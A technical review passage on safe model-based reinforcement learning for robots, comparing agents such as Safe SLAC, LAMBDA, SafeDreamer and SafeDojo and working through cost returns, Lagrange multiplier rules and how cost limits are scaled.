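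DS-SLAC did better than LAMBDA in PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, but in PointGoal2 it earned almost no reward and slightly exceeded the cost limit. Miranda and Bernardino suspect that its critic overestimates cost in the harder tasks because the multiplier learns from fresh data and the critic from old data. They didn't measure the overestimate. Their explanation is also incomplete for DoggoGoal1, where DS-SLAC stayed within the limit but earned far less reward than LAMBDA. With cost below the limit, $\lambda$ should have fallen and offset an overestimate that was the same for all actions. Either $\lambda$ fell too slowly, or the critic overestimated the cost of some actions more than others.

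### Safe SLAC against LAMBDA

Hogewind and colleagues tested Safe SLAC on the six SG6 tasks from camera images, with a cost limit of 25 and three random seeds. In PointGoal2, Safe SLAC needed about 40% more samples to match LAMBDA's performance, and then improved further. LAMBDA's published result for this task comes from 1 million steps, so Safe SLAC would have caught up at roughly 1.4 million. For LAMBDA in PointGoal2, As and colleagues measured a cost rate of 0.043. At that rate, the extra 400,000 steps would add about 17,000 unsafe steps during training, even though Safe SLAC ends with a better policy.

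In DoggoGoal1, Safe SLAC exceeded the limit until Hogewind and colleagues raised the multiplier's learning rate from $2\times10^{-6}$ to $6\times10^{-6}$. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, explains that a high initial multiplier or learning rate can leave the agent with little reward, while a low one can let it violate the constraint. The Doggo robot has to learn to walk before it can travel, and a multiplier with a low learning rate may rise too slowly once it does, though the experiment doesn't establish that this caused the violations. Hogewind and colleagues tuned the rate for this task after the original one failed, so their result is weaker evidence than a success with the original rate would have been.

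The text of the paper gives the multiplier's original learning rate as $2\times10^{-6}$, but the appendix table lists $2\times10^{-4}$. With plain gradient steps, an episode whose cost exceeds the limit by 35 would raise $\lambda$ by 0.00007 at the lower rate and by 0.007 at the higher one. The lower rate is more plausible because it fits the reported increase to $6\times10^{-6}$. The rate in the table also equals the actor's learning rate, but according to *SafeRL-Kit* the policy has to learn on a faster timescale than the multiplier.

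Training Safe SLAC took 10 hours and 14 minutes, 23% less than the 13 hours and 20 minutes for LAMBDA. Running the robot would take much less time than either. According to calculations by As and colleagues, 1 million steps with the Point robot would take about 30 minutes in real life, while training LAMBDA takes around 18 hours on their hardware. Safe SLAC therefore reduces computation but needs more real steps in PointGoal2. That is a good trade in a simulator, but it may not be on a physical robot, where the additional steps can be dangerous.

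### Is LAMBDA too cautious?

Hogewind and colleagues argue that LAMBDA is too pessimistic and so leaves part of its cost budget unused. LAMBDA samples five versions of its world model and uses the highest of their cost estimates. If that estimate is above the real cost, the agent will be more cautious than its budget requires.

The results of As and colleagues let us check this. The table gives LAMBDA's cost at the end of training and compares its reward with that of a version that ignored cost.

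| Task | LAMBDA's cost | Share of the limit of 25 | LAMBDA's reward compared with the version that ignored cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 11.2 | 45% | Similar |
| PointGoal2 | 9.1 | 36% | Lower |
| CarGoal1 | 23.1 | 92% | Similar |
| PointButton1 | 21.7 | 87% | Similar |
| PointPush1 | 21.4 | 86% | Similar, as both failed the task |
| DoggoGoal1 | 11.4 | 46% | Lower |

LAMBDA left more than half of its budget unused in three tasks and used most of it in the other three. In PointGoal1 this did no harm, because the agent earned about as much reward as it would have without a constraint. The criticism therefore applies to PointGoal2 and DoggoGoal1, where LAMBDA could have taken more risk and gave up reward. The evidence for PointGoal2 is mixed, though, because As and colleagues say in their main text that the two versions perform similarly but list the task as an exception in an appendix.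 The costs are also averages over only ten test episodes, so small differences between tasks mean little.

A policy trained inside a model can exploit the model's mistakes about danger, so As and colleagues have good reason to be cautious. They tested a version of LAMBDA that averaged the five models' estimates of cost and reward instead of taking the highest of each. It found policies that were less safe and earned less reward, and it failed to learn PointButton1. Because this version also dropped the high reward estimates that LAMBDA uses to encourage exploration, the test supports the combination but doesn't show how much the pessimism about cost contributed.

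The two positions can be reconciled because the agents learn from different costs. LAMBDA's actor learns from predicted costs, so it needs protection against predictions that are too low. Safe SLAC has less need of a safety margin because its critics learn from recorded costs and its multiplier from real episodes. Whether an unused budget is a fault depends on what the limit means. If 25 is a level of harm the designer is willing to accept, LAMBDA gives up reward unnecessarily in two tasks. If it is a maximum and less harm is better, a cost of 9 is preferable to one of 24.

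### Representation or imagination?

Huang and colleagues describe Safe SLAC's performance on image-based tasks as comparable to LAMBDA's. If so, an agent can perform that well without imagined rollouts. Imagined rollouts also do not guarantee success. Latyshev and colleagues report that SafeDreamer failed to learn in DoggoGoal1 and AntGoal1, where model-free methods succeeded.

It is much harder to tell how much imagination adds. The PointGoal2 results are consistent with the idea that it saves real steps, but the two agents also have different latent models, actor updates, multiplier rules and ways of handling uncertainty. LAMBDA's scores come from five seeds and Safe SLAC's from three, and with only three runs, one outlier can change the average considerably. Safe SLAC also trained for more steps, which may be enough to explain its higher final performance in PointGoal2. As Miranda and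 Bernardino point out, Hogewind and colleagues published their results only as graphs, which rules out a precise comparison.

A good latent state isn't enough. DS-SLAC uses the same latent model as Safe SLAC with a different cost critic, and its designers report that it does significantly worse in the harder tasks. When Huang and colleagues reran Safe SLAC, its cost stopped falling at a certain level, which they attributed to an inaccurate world model. Safe SLAC never acts on its model's forecasts, so the inaccuracy would have to be in the inferred latent states, but the critic or the multiplier could equally be responsible.

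A fairer test would keep Safe SLAC's model, critics and multiplier rule and only add imagined rollouts to the training data. Lee and colleagues called adding such rollouts a natural extension of SLAC, which they describe as "fully model-free" because it does not use the model's predictions.

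## Training the policy on imagined rollouts

Unlike Safe SLAC, LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag (the background-planning variant of SafeDreamer) train the actor and critics on rollouts that the world model generates. Suppose the robot once drove straight into a hazard. Safe SLAC can learn from the recording that driving straight led to the hazard, but the recording doesn't show where a left turn would have led. LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag can start an imagined rollout from the moment before the hazard, have the actor turn left, and learn from the predicted outcome.

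### One round of training

Both agents repeat the following steps.

1. The agent draws recorded sequences from the replay buffer, and the encoder infers a latent state for every recorded step. BSRP-Lag uses 64 sequences of 16 steps, which gives 1,024 starting points.
2. From each starting point, the agent generates a 15-step imagined rollout with its current actor.
3. For each imagined state, the two critics estimate the reward and cost still to come.
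4. The agent combines these estimates with the predicted rewards and costs into a reward return and a cost return for each imagined state.
5. Each critic moves its estimates towards the corresponding returns.
6. The agent adjusts the actor to raise the reward return and lower the cost return, with the Lagrange multiplier as the weight on cost.

Between updates, the robot acts in the real environment with its latest actor, and the new steps go into the buffer. Huang and colleagues first fill SafeDreamer's buffer using a random policy, so SafeDreamer, like Safe SLAC, can incur cost in the real environment before it has learned anything.

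Starting from recorded states also gives the agent more practice near hazards. The robot begins each episode in a safe area, and 15 imagined steps from there might not reach a hazard. Recorded sequences come from all parts of an episode, so some rollouts start at a hazard's edge.

### From predicted costs to a cost return

The agents compute returns with TD(λ), a rule from temporal-difference learning that mixes the model's predicted costs with the critic's estimates. The λ in the name is a mixing weight and has nothing to do with the Lagrange multiplier, so the formula below calls it $\kappa$. For a rollout that ends at step $H$, the cost return is

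$$C^{\kappa}(s_t)=\begin{cases}c(s_t)+\gamma\big[(1-\kappa)\,V_c(s_{t+1})+\kappa\,C^{\kappa}(s_{t+1})\big] & t<H,\\[2pt] V_c(s_H) & t=H.\end{cases}$$

Here $c(s_t)$ is the predicted cost, $V_c$ is the cost critic and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\kappa=0$, the return uses one predicted cost and the critic's estimate of all later costs. With $\kappa=1$, it adds up all the predicted costs in the rollout and uses the critic only for costs beyond its end. Raising $\kappa$ therefore makes the return depend less on the critic's errors and more on the model's. SafeDreamer uses $\kappa=0.95$ and $\gamma=0.997$.

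For example, the robot might head for a hazard in a three-step rollout, and the model might predict that it will be inside the hazard at the third state. If the critic hasn't yet learned about this hazard, its estimates will be too low.

| Imagined state | Predicted cost | Critic's estimate | Cost return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 0 | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| $s_2$ | 0 | 0.20 | 1.45 |
| $s_3$ | 1 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
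| $s_4$ (end) | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The calculation runs backwards from the end:

$$\begin{aligned}
C^{\kappa}(s_4)&=0.50,\\
C^{\kappa}(s_3)&=1+0.997\,(0.05\times0.50+0.95\times0.50)\approx1.50,\\
C^{\kappa}(s_2)&=0+0.997\,(0.05\times0.60+0.95\times1.50)\approx1.45,\\
C^{\kappa}(s_1)&=0+0.997\,(0.05\times0.20+0.95\times1.45)\approx1.38.
\end{aligned}$$

The critic's estimate for $s_1$ now moves from 0.10 towards 1.38, although the hazard is two steps away. With $\kappa=0$, the target for $s_1$ would have been only 0.20, and the estimate would have needed several more updates to reflect the hazard. The effect weakens with distance. In a longer rollout, a predicted cost ten steps ahead has a direct weight of $(0.997\times0.95)^{10}$, or about 0.58, and the target relies on the critic's estimates for the rest.

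The same calculation carries the model's errors into the returns. If the cost head misses the hazard at $s_3$, the returns for the three states fall to between 0.45 and 0.50, and the critic learns to rate the route as fairly safe.

### How the actor learns through the model

In LAMBDA, the actor learns from the slope of the returns. Every part of an imagined rollout is a differentiable function, so As and colleagues can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted rewards and costs that follow. The effect of an action on the cost two steps later, for example, includes the product

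$$\frac{\partial c_{t+2}}{\partial s_{t+2}}\cdot\frac{\partial s_{t+2}}{\partial s_{t+1}}\cdot\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial a_t}.$$

The factors, read from right to left, describe how the action changes the next latent state, how that change affects the following state, and how the cost changes as a result. The action also affects cost by changing what the actor does next, and the full gradient includes this effect. Sampling would normally block the gradient because a random draw can't be differentiated. The standard solution is to draw the noise separately and treat the sample as a smooth function of the noise and the network's outputs.

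Suppose that steering 0.1 further left lowers the cost return by 0.10 and the reward return by 0.01. With a multiplier of 0.05, the cost reduction is worth 0.005, which is less than the lost reward, so the gradient turns the robot back towards the hazard. With a multiplier of 0.2, the reduction is worth 0.02, which is more than the lost reward, so the gradient turns the robot away. The two effects balance at a multiplier of 0.1.

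These gradients show the actor which way to change an action, whereas PPO-Lagrangian estimates this direction by trying different actions and comparing the results. The gradients can be wrong even when the model predicts the cost of recorded actions well, because it can still misjudge how the cost would change with a different action. A cost head that outputs a probability helps because the probability can rise gradually as the robot approaches a hazard. A hard label of 0 or 1 is flat everywhere except at the boundary, so it would give the actor no direction.

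BSRP-Lag maximises reward and entropy and minimises cost in the same kind of rollout. Huang and colleagues state that they compute the gradient by stochastic backpropagation, which passes it through the sampled steps. However, their printed loss applies a stop-gradient operator to both the reward and cost returns. Taken literally, this would leave entropy as the only term that trains the actor. The agent learned to drive, so the printed loss cannot describe its training exactly.

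SafeDreamer builds on DreamerV3, which also changes the representation and the critics. SafeDreamer's latent variables are discrete, while LAMBDA's are continuous. Sampling a category is not differentiable, so the later Dreamer agents treat it as differentiable when they compute gradients.

The critics change because cost is hard to predict as a plain number. It is zero for long stretches and then suddenly large. SafeDreamer compresses each return with the function

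$$\mathrm{symlog}(x)=\mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1),$$

which turns 1 into 0.69 and 100 into 4.6, so a rare large return doesn't dominate the critic's training. The critic then predicts probabilities over a row of fixed values between −20 and 20. Its training target is "two-hot", meaning that it divides the probability between the two nearest values. The return of 1.38 from the example becomes 0.87. If the fixed values were one unit apart, the target would be 13% on 0 and 87% on 1.

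This design can make the critic underestimate cost, because SafeDreamer averages the compressed values before reversing the compression. Suppose a latent state leads to a cost of 0 with probability 0.9 and a cost of 20 with probability 0.1. The true average is 2, but the average compressed value is $0.1\times\ln 21\approx0.30$, which converts back to only 0.36. The error disappears when every rollout from a state has the same cost, and it is greatest for rare but long violations. TD(λ) limits the error because the 15 predicted costs enter the return without this distortion.

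### How imagination can replace real violations

LAMBDA's settings determine how much it practises for each real episode:

$$32\ \text{sequences}\times50\ \text{states}\times15\ \text{steps}\times5\ \text{models}\times100\ \text{updates}=12{,}000{,}000.$$

The five models are the sampled versions of LAMBDA's world model. Because an episode has 1,000 steps, the agent imagines 12,000 steps for every real one. If the robot spends 2.5% of its time in hazards in both settings, it takes 300,000 unsafe steps in imagination and 25 in the real environment per episode.

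Training on imagined rollouts can reduce real violations because the actor can improve many times between real episodes. PPO-Lagrangian needs fresh real experience for each round of updates, so a policy that still drives into hazards must keep doing so to learn. LAMBDA makes 100 updates between episodes without moving the robot. In that time, the agent can discover that a shortcut incurs too much cost, try a detour and refine it. The total training cost is the cost rate times the number of real steps. Imagination can lower the rate by making the policy safer sooner, and it can lower the number of steps by reducing how many episodes the policy needs.

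The 12 million imagined steps all start from recorded states, many of which the agent has used before, and all five models learned from the same recordings. The only new information about the world comes from the 1,000 real steps. If the robot has never touched a gremlin, the cost head has no recorded example of that danger, and more imagined rollouts will not provide one. The agent needs some real violations, or recordings of violations from elsewhere, to learn what to avoid.

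### Comparing 15 steps with a 1,000-step limit

The cost limit applies to a whole episode, but the agent imagines only 15 steps. At a steady cost of 0.025 per step, the episode cost is 25 and the predicted costs in one rollout add up to just 0.375. The cost return is larger than that because it includes the critic's estimate of everything after the rollout, but discounting keeps it to about 5 at a discount factor of 0.995. An agent that compared this return directly with 25 would accept a policy with five times the intended cost. For an episode of $T$ steps, a matching limit on the discounted return is

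$$d_\gamma=d\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{(1-\gamma)\,T},$$

which turns 25 into 4.97. This conversion assumes that the cost is spread evenly. A robot that spends its first 25 steps in a hazard and is safe afterwards has a discounted cost of 23.6 at the start of the episode. If the 25 unsafe steps come at the end, its discounted cost is 0.18. The episode cost is 25 in both cases, so no fixed conversion is right for both. Averaging over starting points from the whole episode reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, especially since the buffer also holds states that older, less careful policies visited.

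LAMBDA averages its cost value over the imagined horizon before comparing it with the limit, but the paper by As and colleagues gives no formula for converting the limit of 25. If the agent used 25 unchanged and each imagined step stood for one real step, it would tolerate a cost of 125 per episode. LAMBDA's trained policies had costs between 9 and 23, so it probably used a tighter threshold. Its pessimistic cost estimates could also explain part of the difference.

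SafeDreamer's online planner multiplies the average predicted cost per step by the episode length, which puts it on the same scale as the limit. For BSRP-Lag, the equation in the main text subtracts the limit from the cost return of a single state. In the appendix, Huang and colleagues explain that they add up the cost returns over the horizon and treat the sum as the episode's cost. They chose the sum over the average because it produced policies with costs closer to zero.

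Suppose BSRP-Lag compares these quantities with its limit of 2 without further scaling. It repeats each action for four simulator steps, so an episode has 250 decisions.

- **Average over the horizon:** the average cost return must stay below 2. At a discount factor of 0.997, this allows a steady cost of 0.006 per decision, or 1.5 per episode.
- **Sum over the horizon:** 15 returns must together stay below 2, so each can be only 0.13 on average. This allows 0.0004 per decision, or 0.1 per episode.

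Summing the returns therefore makes the limit 15 times stricter. A nominal limit of 2 is not the same constraint for BSRP-Lag as for an agent that checks the cost of real episodes, and BSRP-Lag's low final cost comes partly from summing the returns. Huang and colleagues also report that BSRP-Lag could work with a limit of zero in some tasks, though it then needed more data to converge.

### Results of the trained policies

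Huang and colleagues compared BSRP-Lag with DreamerV3, which also learns from imagined rollouts but ignores cost. In Car-Racing, the agent sees a car from above and steers, accelerates and brakes it on a track that changes every episode. Each step on which a wheel skids has a cost of 1. In FormulaOne, the agent starts at one of seven checkpoints and has to reach a goal without hitting barriers or the track's fences.

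| Task | Agent | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | BSRP-Lag | 763.1 | 0.04 |
| Car-Racing | DreamerV3 | 775.1 | 580.1 |
| FormulaOne | BSRP-Lag | 25.3 | 0.43 |
| FormulaOne | DreamerV3 | 32.2 | 56.36 |

In Car-Racing, BSRP-Lag earned 1.5% less reward than DreamerV3 and almost never skidded. DreamerV3 skidded constantly because its training did not penalize skidding, though avoiding skids reduced speed very little. The loss of reward was larger in FormulaOne, at 21%.

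These figures are for trained policies and exclude the cost that the agents incurred while learning. During training, BSRP-Lag's cost was close to zero after 200,000 steps in Car-Racing and after 1.5 million in FormulaOne. Since both agents learn in imagination, the comparison shows the effect of the cost constraint but not whether imagination itself reduces violations.

BSRP-Lag also did well in MetaDrive, a driving simulator in which the car incurs a cost for colliding or leaving the road. After 4 million steps, it reached its destination in all ten tests with an average cost of 2.2. When traffic ahead was dense, the car stopped and waited for it to thin out. Huang and colleagues trained and tested the agent on the same road and varied only the positions of the vehicles, so the result doesn't show how it would drive on a new road.

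On five image-based Safety-Gymnasium tasks, BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. Both used a nominal cost limit of 2 and imagined 15 steps. DreamerV3's better model and critics may well have contributed to the difference, but the sum over the horizon also makes BSRP-Lag's limit much stricter than its nominal value. The comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

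### SafeDojo: practising inside a video model

*SafeDojo*, from June 2026, applies the same idea to a much larger policy. The vision-language-action model that controls the robot arm has 7 billion parameters, and the world model, a video generator, has 14 billion. The world model predicts the next eight frames and their latent states from the current scene and eight proposed actions. A classifier scores each frame for task success, and the cost head estimates the risk of contact.

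SafeDojo trains its policy with a Lagrangian form of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. It does not use critics or send gradients through the world model.

1. The policy makes 16 imagined attempts from the same starting image and instruction. Each can last up to 240 steps, or 512 for the longest tasks.
2. Each attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, the average success score over all steps, and a cost $c_i$, the average contact probability over its 16 riskiest steps.
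3. The agent subtracts the group's average reward from each $r_i$ and divides by the group's standard deviation. This gives a reward advantage $\hat A^r_i$. It calculates a cost advantage $\hat A^c_i$ in the same way.
4. It combines them with the multiplier as $\hat A^r_i-\lambda\hat A^c_i$. Actions from attempts with a positive result become more likely, and those from attempts with a negative result become less likely. Clipping limits the size of each change.

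For example, a group of four attempts might have rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, with a cost of 0.5 for the highest-reward attempt and 0.1 for each of the others. With $\lambda=0.2$, the combined advantages of the two highest-reward attempts are 1.00 and 0.56, so the policy learns mostly from the risky attempt. With $\lambda=0.6$, the advantages are 0.30 and 0.79, so the safer attempt has more influence.

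Comparing attempts within a group gives the policy no signal to become safer if all 16 attempts carry the same high risk, because every cost advantage is then zero. Raising the multiplier doesn't help, because it multiplies that zero. The policy first has to try something less dangerous by chance.

Imagining a whole attempt avoids comparing 15 steps with a full episode, but the cost limit of 0.2 still isn't a limit on collisions. An attempt with three steps of certain contact and no risk elsewhere has a cost of 3/16, or 0.19, which is under the limit. In the paper's ablation task, the chosen policy had a predicted cost of 0.101, about half the limit, but touched an obstacle in 28% of its test episodes. According to the paper, meeting the limit on predicted cost doesn't establish that the policy meets the original constraint in deployment.

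### SafeDojo's results

The simulated tests use SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects around an obstacle. In Level I, the obstacle is near the target object. In Level II, it is farther away, in the arm's path. No method trained on the Level II layouts. The physical tests cover five tasks, such as putting bread into a toaster, with ten trials per task for each method.

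All methods start from OpenVLA-OFT, a policy trained to imitate collision-free demonstrations. AEGIS adds a filter that corrects unsafe actions. SafeVLA uses constrained reinforcement learning without a world model, and WMPO uses a world model without a safety constraint. A "safe success" is a completed task with no collision. All figures are percentages, and the collision-free columns average the paper's per-task results.

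| Method | Level I: safe success | Level I: collision-free | Level II: safe success | Level II: collision-free | Physical robot: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 39.0 | 63.9 | 43.4 | 70.6 | 10 |
| AEGIS | 28.5 | 81.5 | 30.5 | 88.5 | 16 |
| SafeVLA | 45.0 | 71.3 | 49.5 | 75.9 | 36 |
| WMPO | 44.9 | 64.4 | 46.1 | 68.3 | 18 |
| SafeDojo | 53.3 | 72.8 | 49.6 | 73.8 | 70 |

On Level I, SafeDojo clearly outperforms SafeVLA in safe success, mostly because it completes more tasks (64.5%, compared with 54.3%). It avoids collisions only slightly more often. On Level II, it leads in safe success by a single episode if each task had 50 trials, as the percentages suggest, and SafeVLA has fewer episodes with a collision. The simulated results therefore support the claim that practice in a world model makes the policy more capable at a similar level of safety. They are weaker evidence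 that it makes the policy safer than constrained training without a world model does.

The comparison with WMPO is more informative about the constraint, because both methods learn in a world model and train a separate policy for each task. SafeDojo has fewer collisions on both levels. On the physical robot, WMPO completed 52% of its trials but only 18% without touching the obstacle, while SafeDojo completed 76%, and 70% without touching it. SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA is also much larger on the robot than in simulation. With 50 trials per method, chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size, but five tasks with one box-shaped obstacle are a narrow test.

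The ablations give less support to adjusting the multiplier during training. On one task, fixing it at its initial value of 0.3 lowered safe success only from 48% to 46%. Changing the initial value had a far greater effect: safe success was 38% at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training lasts only 20 to 100 policy updates, so the multiplier has little time to move away from a poor initial value. A Lagrangian method is supposed to remove the need to tune the weight by trial and error, but the designer still has to do so here.

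SafeDojo also needs a lot of data before its imagined rollouts are useful. For each of SafeLIBERO's four task groups, its world model and cost head learned from 1,500 simulated trajectories, half of which contained collisions. Adapting to the physical robot took another 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. The policy then trained without causing further collisions. The paper reports 4,282 unsafe trajectories in the training of one SafeVLA policy, 5.7 times as many as the 750 in SafeDojo's data for a task group. This reduction in unsafe experience is measured against only one SafeVLA policy, and it depends on a simulator in which collisions are harmless. Without a simulator, the 750 unsafe trajectories per group would have to come from real robots or existing recordings.

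## Setting the multiplier and the cost limit

In SafeDojo's tests, the starting value of the Lagrange multiplier mattered far more than whether the agent adjusted it afterwards. Most other agents train long enough to adjust it many times, which requires an estimate of the current policy's cost and a rule for updating the multiplier from that estimate.

### Real or imagined cost

The estimate can come from real episodes or from imagined rollouts. Safe SLAC and OSRP-Lag, the variant of SafeDreamer that combines online planning with a multiplier, use the cost of real episodes. LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag use the cost returns of their imagined rollouts. SafeDojo also relies on predicted cost, because its policy acts only inside the world model during training.

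Imagined cost is available sooner than real cost. LAMBDA makes 100 updates between real episodes and can adjust its multiplier at each one, so the multiplier can rise before the robot drives into a hazard. An agent that uses real cost gets one measurement per 1,000 steps. That measurement is noisy, since a policy that averages 25 may incur 0 in one episode and 60 in the next. It also describes the policy that collected the episode, which the agent may have changed since.

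The drawback of imagined cost is that the multiplier inherits the model's errors. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, work out how large the effect is. Their agent, CA-MAMBA, trains teams on imagined rollouts but sets one shared multiplier from the real cost of each finished episode. For a rollout of $H$ steps, they prove that the real discounted cost $J_c^H$ and the imagined one $\hat J_c^H$ differ by exactly

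$$J_c^H-\hat J_c^H=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(B_c(t)+\gamma B_V(t)\big).$$

$B_c(t)$ is the average amount by which the cost head underestimates the cost of step $t$. $B_V(t)$ is the average amount by which a wrong prediction of the next state makes the remaining cost look too low. Both averages cover the states the real system visits, and errors of opposite sign cancel.

Shmueli and Shperberg compared the imagined cost with the real cost in 18 training runs, and the imagined cost was too low in 17. With CA-MAMBA's usual multiplier, it was about a third lower than the real cost. If the same shortfall applied to a whole episode, a multiplier that settled at an imagined cost of 25 would leave the real cost at about 37. A designer could lower the limit to compensate, but would need to know the size of the error. The margin that Shmueli and Shperberg derive becomes useless once the average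 transition error of the whole team exceeds 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their training logs aren't enough to show that the error is that small.

A multiplier driven by real cost comes with a guarantee that holds however wrong the model is. Suppose the agent updates $\lambda$ after each episode with the basic rule, $\lambda\leftarrow\max(0,\lambda+\eta(C_k-d))$, where $C_k$ is the episode's cost and $d$ the limit. Each update changes $\lambda$ by at least $\eta(C_k-d)$, because cutting it off at zero can only make it larger. Adding up $K$ updates and rearranging gives

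$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}C_k-d\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\eta K}.$$

If $\lambda$ levels off, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the average real cost over training ends up at or below the limit. This guarantee covers only the average, and the rule doesn't ensure that $\lambda$ will level off.

### The augmented Lagrangian

LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag use a more elaborate rule. In the basic Lagrangian problem, the best $\lambda$ for a given policy jumps from zero to infinity as soon as the policy breaks the limit. As and colleagues smooth this jump by adding a term that keeps the new multiplier close to the previous one, $\lambda_k$. With $\Delta=J_c(\pi)-d$ for the excess cost and $\mu$ for a positive number called the penalty, the problem becomes

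$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big[J(\pi)-\lambda\Delta+\frac{1}{2\mu}(\lambda-\lambda_k)^2\Big].$$

The LAMBDA paper prints the last weight as $1/\mu$, but only $1/(2\mu)$ leads to the update that follows it. For a fixed policy, the bracket is a parabola in $\lambda$. Setting its slope to zero gives

$$-\Delta+\frac{\lambda-\lambda_k}{\mu}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\lambda_k+\mu\Delta.$$

If this value is negative, the lowest permitted point of the parabola is at $\lambda=0$. Putting the solution back into the bracket turns it into $J(\pi)-\Psi$, where the penalty term $\Psi$ and the new multiplier have two cases:

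$$(\Psi,\ \lambda_{k+1})=\begin{cases}\big(\lambda_k\Delta+\tfrac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2,\ \ \lambda_k+\mu\Delta\big) & \text{if }\lambda_k+\mu\Delta\ge0,\\[4pt]\big(-\tfrac{\lambda_k^2}{2\mu},\ \ 0\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the first case, the slope of $\Psi$ with respect to cost is $\lambda_k+\mu\Delta$, which is the new multiplier. The actor therefore responds to an excess in the same update, without waiting for $\lambda$ to build up. In the second case, $\Psi$ doesn't depend on cost, so the actor maximizes only reward.

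BSRP-Lag starts with a multiplier of 0.01 and a penalty of 1. Suppose the limit is 25 and the agent estimates costs of 27, 24.5 and 22 in three successive updates.

| Estimated cost | Excess $\Delta$ | Old multiplier | $\lambda_k+\mu\Delta$ | Penalty term $\Psi$ | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | +2 | 0.01 | 2.01 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| 24.5 | −0.5 | 2.01 | 1.51 | −0.88 | 1.51 |
| 22 | −3 | 1.51 | −1.49 | −1.14 | 0 |

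After the second update, the cost is already below the limit, but the actor still gives it a weight of 1.51. The larger slack in the third update reduces the weight to zero.

The penalty sets how fast the multiplier changes. Huang and colleagues list a starting penalty of $5\times10^{-9}$ and a starting multiplier of $10^{-6}$ for the LAMBDA agent in their comparison, so an excess of 2 raises the multiplier by only $10^{-8}$. LAMBDA's penalty grows during training, but the agent starts with almost no weight on cost, whereas BSRP-Lag reacts strongly to its first violation. This is another possible reason for BSRP-Lag's 94.3% lower cost, besides its better model and stricter effective limit.

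### The PID Lagrangian

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats the multiplier as a controller, like a thermostat. The basic rule adds up past excesses over the limit. This is integral control, and on its own it tends to oscillate. While the cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ keeps rising, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit, and the cost then drops well below it. $\lambda$ then falls until the cost climbs back to the limit, when $\lambda$ is at its lowest and the next violation begins.

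Their rule adds a proportional term and a derivative term:

$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,D_k\big),$$

$$I_k=\max(0,\,I_{k-1}+\Delta_k),\qquad D_k=\max(0,\,C_k-C_{k-1}).$$

The proportional term reacts to the current excess $\Delta_k=C_k-d$. The integral $I_k$ grows while a violation persists, and Stooke and colleagues keep it because the other two terms can't remove a small, steady violation. The derivative term $D_k$ reacts to rising cost, even below the limit, but not to falling cost.

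This example uses SafeDreamer's gains of $K_P=0.1$, $K_I=0.01$ and $K_D=0.01$ with a limit of 25, and starts from an episode with a cost of exactly 25 and an integral of zero.

| Episode cost | Excess | Integral | Increase | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 45 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 20 | −5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The multiplier returns to zero as soon as the cost is below the limit, whereas with the integral term alone it would still be 0.25. Stooke and colleagues point out that the quadratic penalty in the augmented Lagrangian has a similar damping effect.

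In Safety Gym, the basic rule produced oscillations or slow overshoot in most environments. On DoggoButton1, proportional control damped the oscillations, and the derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting the limit. Raising $K_I$ also stopped the oscillations, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the agent earned less reward. *Saute RL* (2022), which compares model-free agents on a different set of tasks, reports no significant difference between a PID Lagrangian and ordinary TRPO-Lagrangian, even after extensive tuning. In its Car Goal task, the PID agent had a lower average cost (13.7, compared with 16.7) at the same reward, but its worst 1% of episodes had costs of 83 or more, compared with 64. The benefit seems to depend on the task and on how badly the basic rule oscillates there.

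### SafeDreamer's integral and its cap

OSRP-Lag applies a PID rule to the cost of real episodes. The algorithm printed in the SafeDreamer paper differs from the original rule in one line, which updates the integral with the increase in cost, $D_k$, instead of the excess over the limit, giving $I_k=\max(0,I_{k-1}+D_k)$. Because $D_k$ is never negative, this integral can never fall.

Suppose the limit is 2 and the episode costs alternate between 0 and 1. The robot never breaks the limit, so the original integral and multiplier both stay at zero. The printed integral grows by 1 every second episode, reaching 30 after 60 episodes and adding 0.3 to the multiplier. The printed update can also set the multiplier too low. If the cost rises from 0 to 2.5 and stays there, the original multiplier keeps climbing until the violation ends, while the printed one stops at 0.075. Huang and colleagues state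 that their update is consistent with the original, so the line may be a misprint, but anyone who implements the algorithm as printed will get a different controller.

SafeDreamer's settings also cap the multiplier at 0.1. The proportional gain is 0.1 as well, so one unsafe step over the limit is enough to reach the cap. In the three-episode example above, the multiplier would be 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so it mostly switches on and off rather than scaling with the size of the violation.

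A cap weakens the guarantee that the agent will respect the limit. Without one, a policy that breaks the limit faces an unbounded penalty. If $\lambda$ can't exceed a cap $\Lambda$, the inner minimum is

$$\min_{0\le\lambda\le\Lambda}\big[J(\pi)-\lambda\Delta\big]=J(\pi)-\Lambda\max(0,\Delta),$$

and breaking the limit pays whenever it gains more than $\Lambda$ in reward per unit of excess cost. With a cap of 0.1, a policy that spends ten extra steps in hazards is preferable if it earns more than one extra unit of reward. The guarantee on the average real cost fails as well, because it relies on $\lambda$ rising after every violation.

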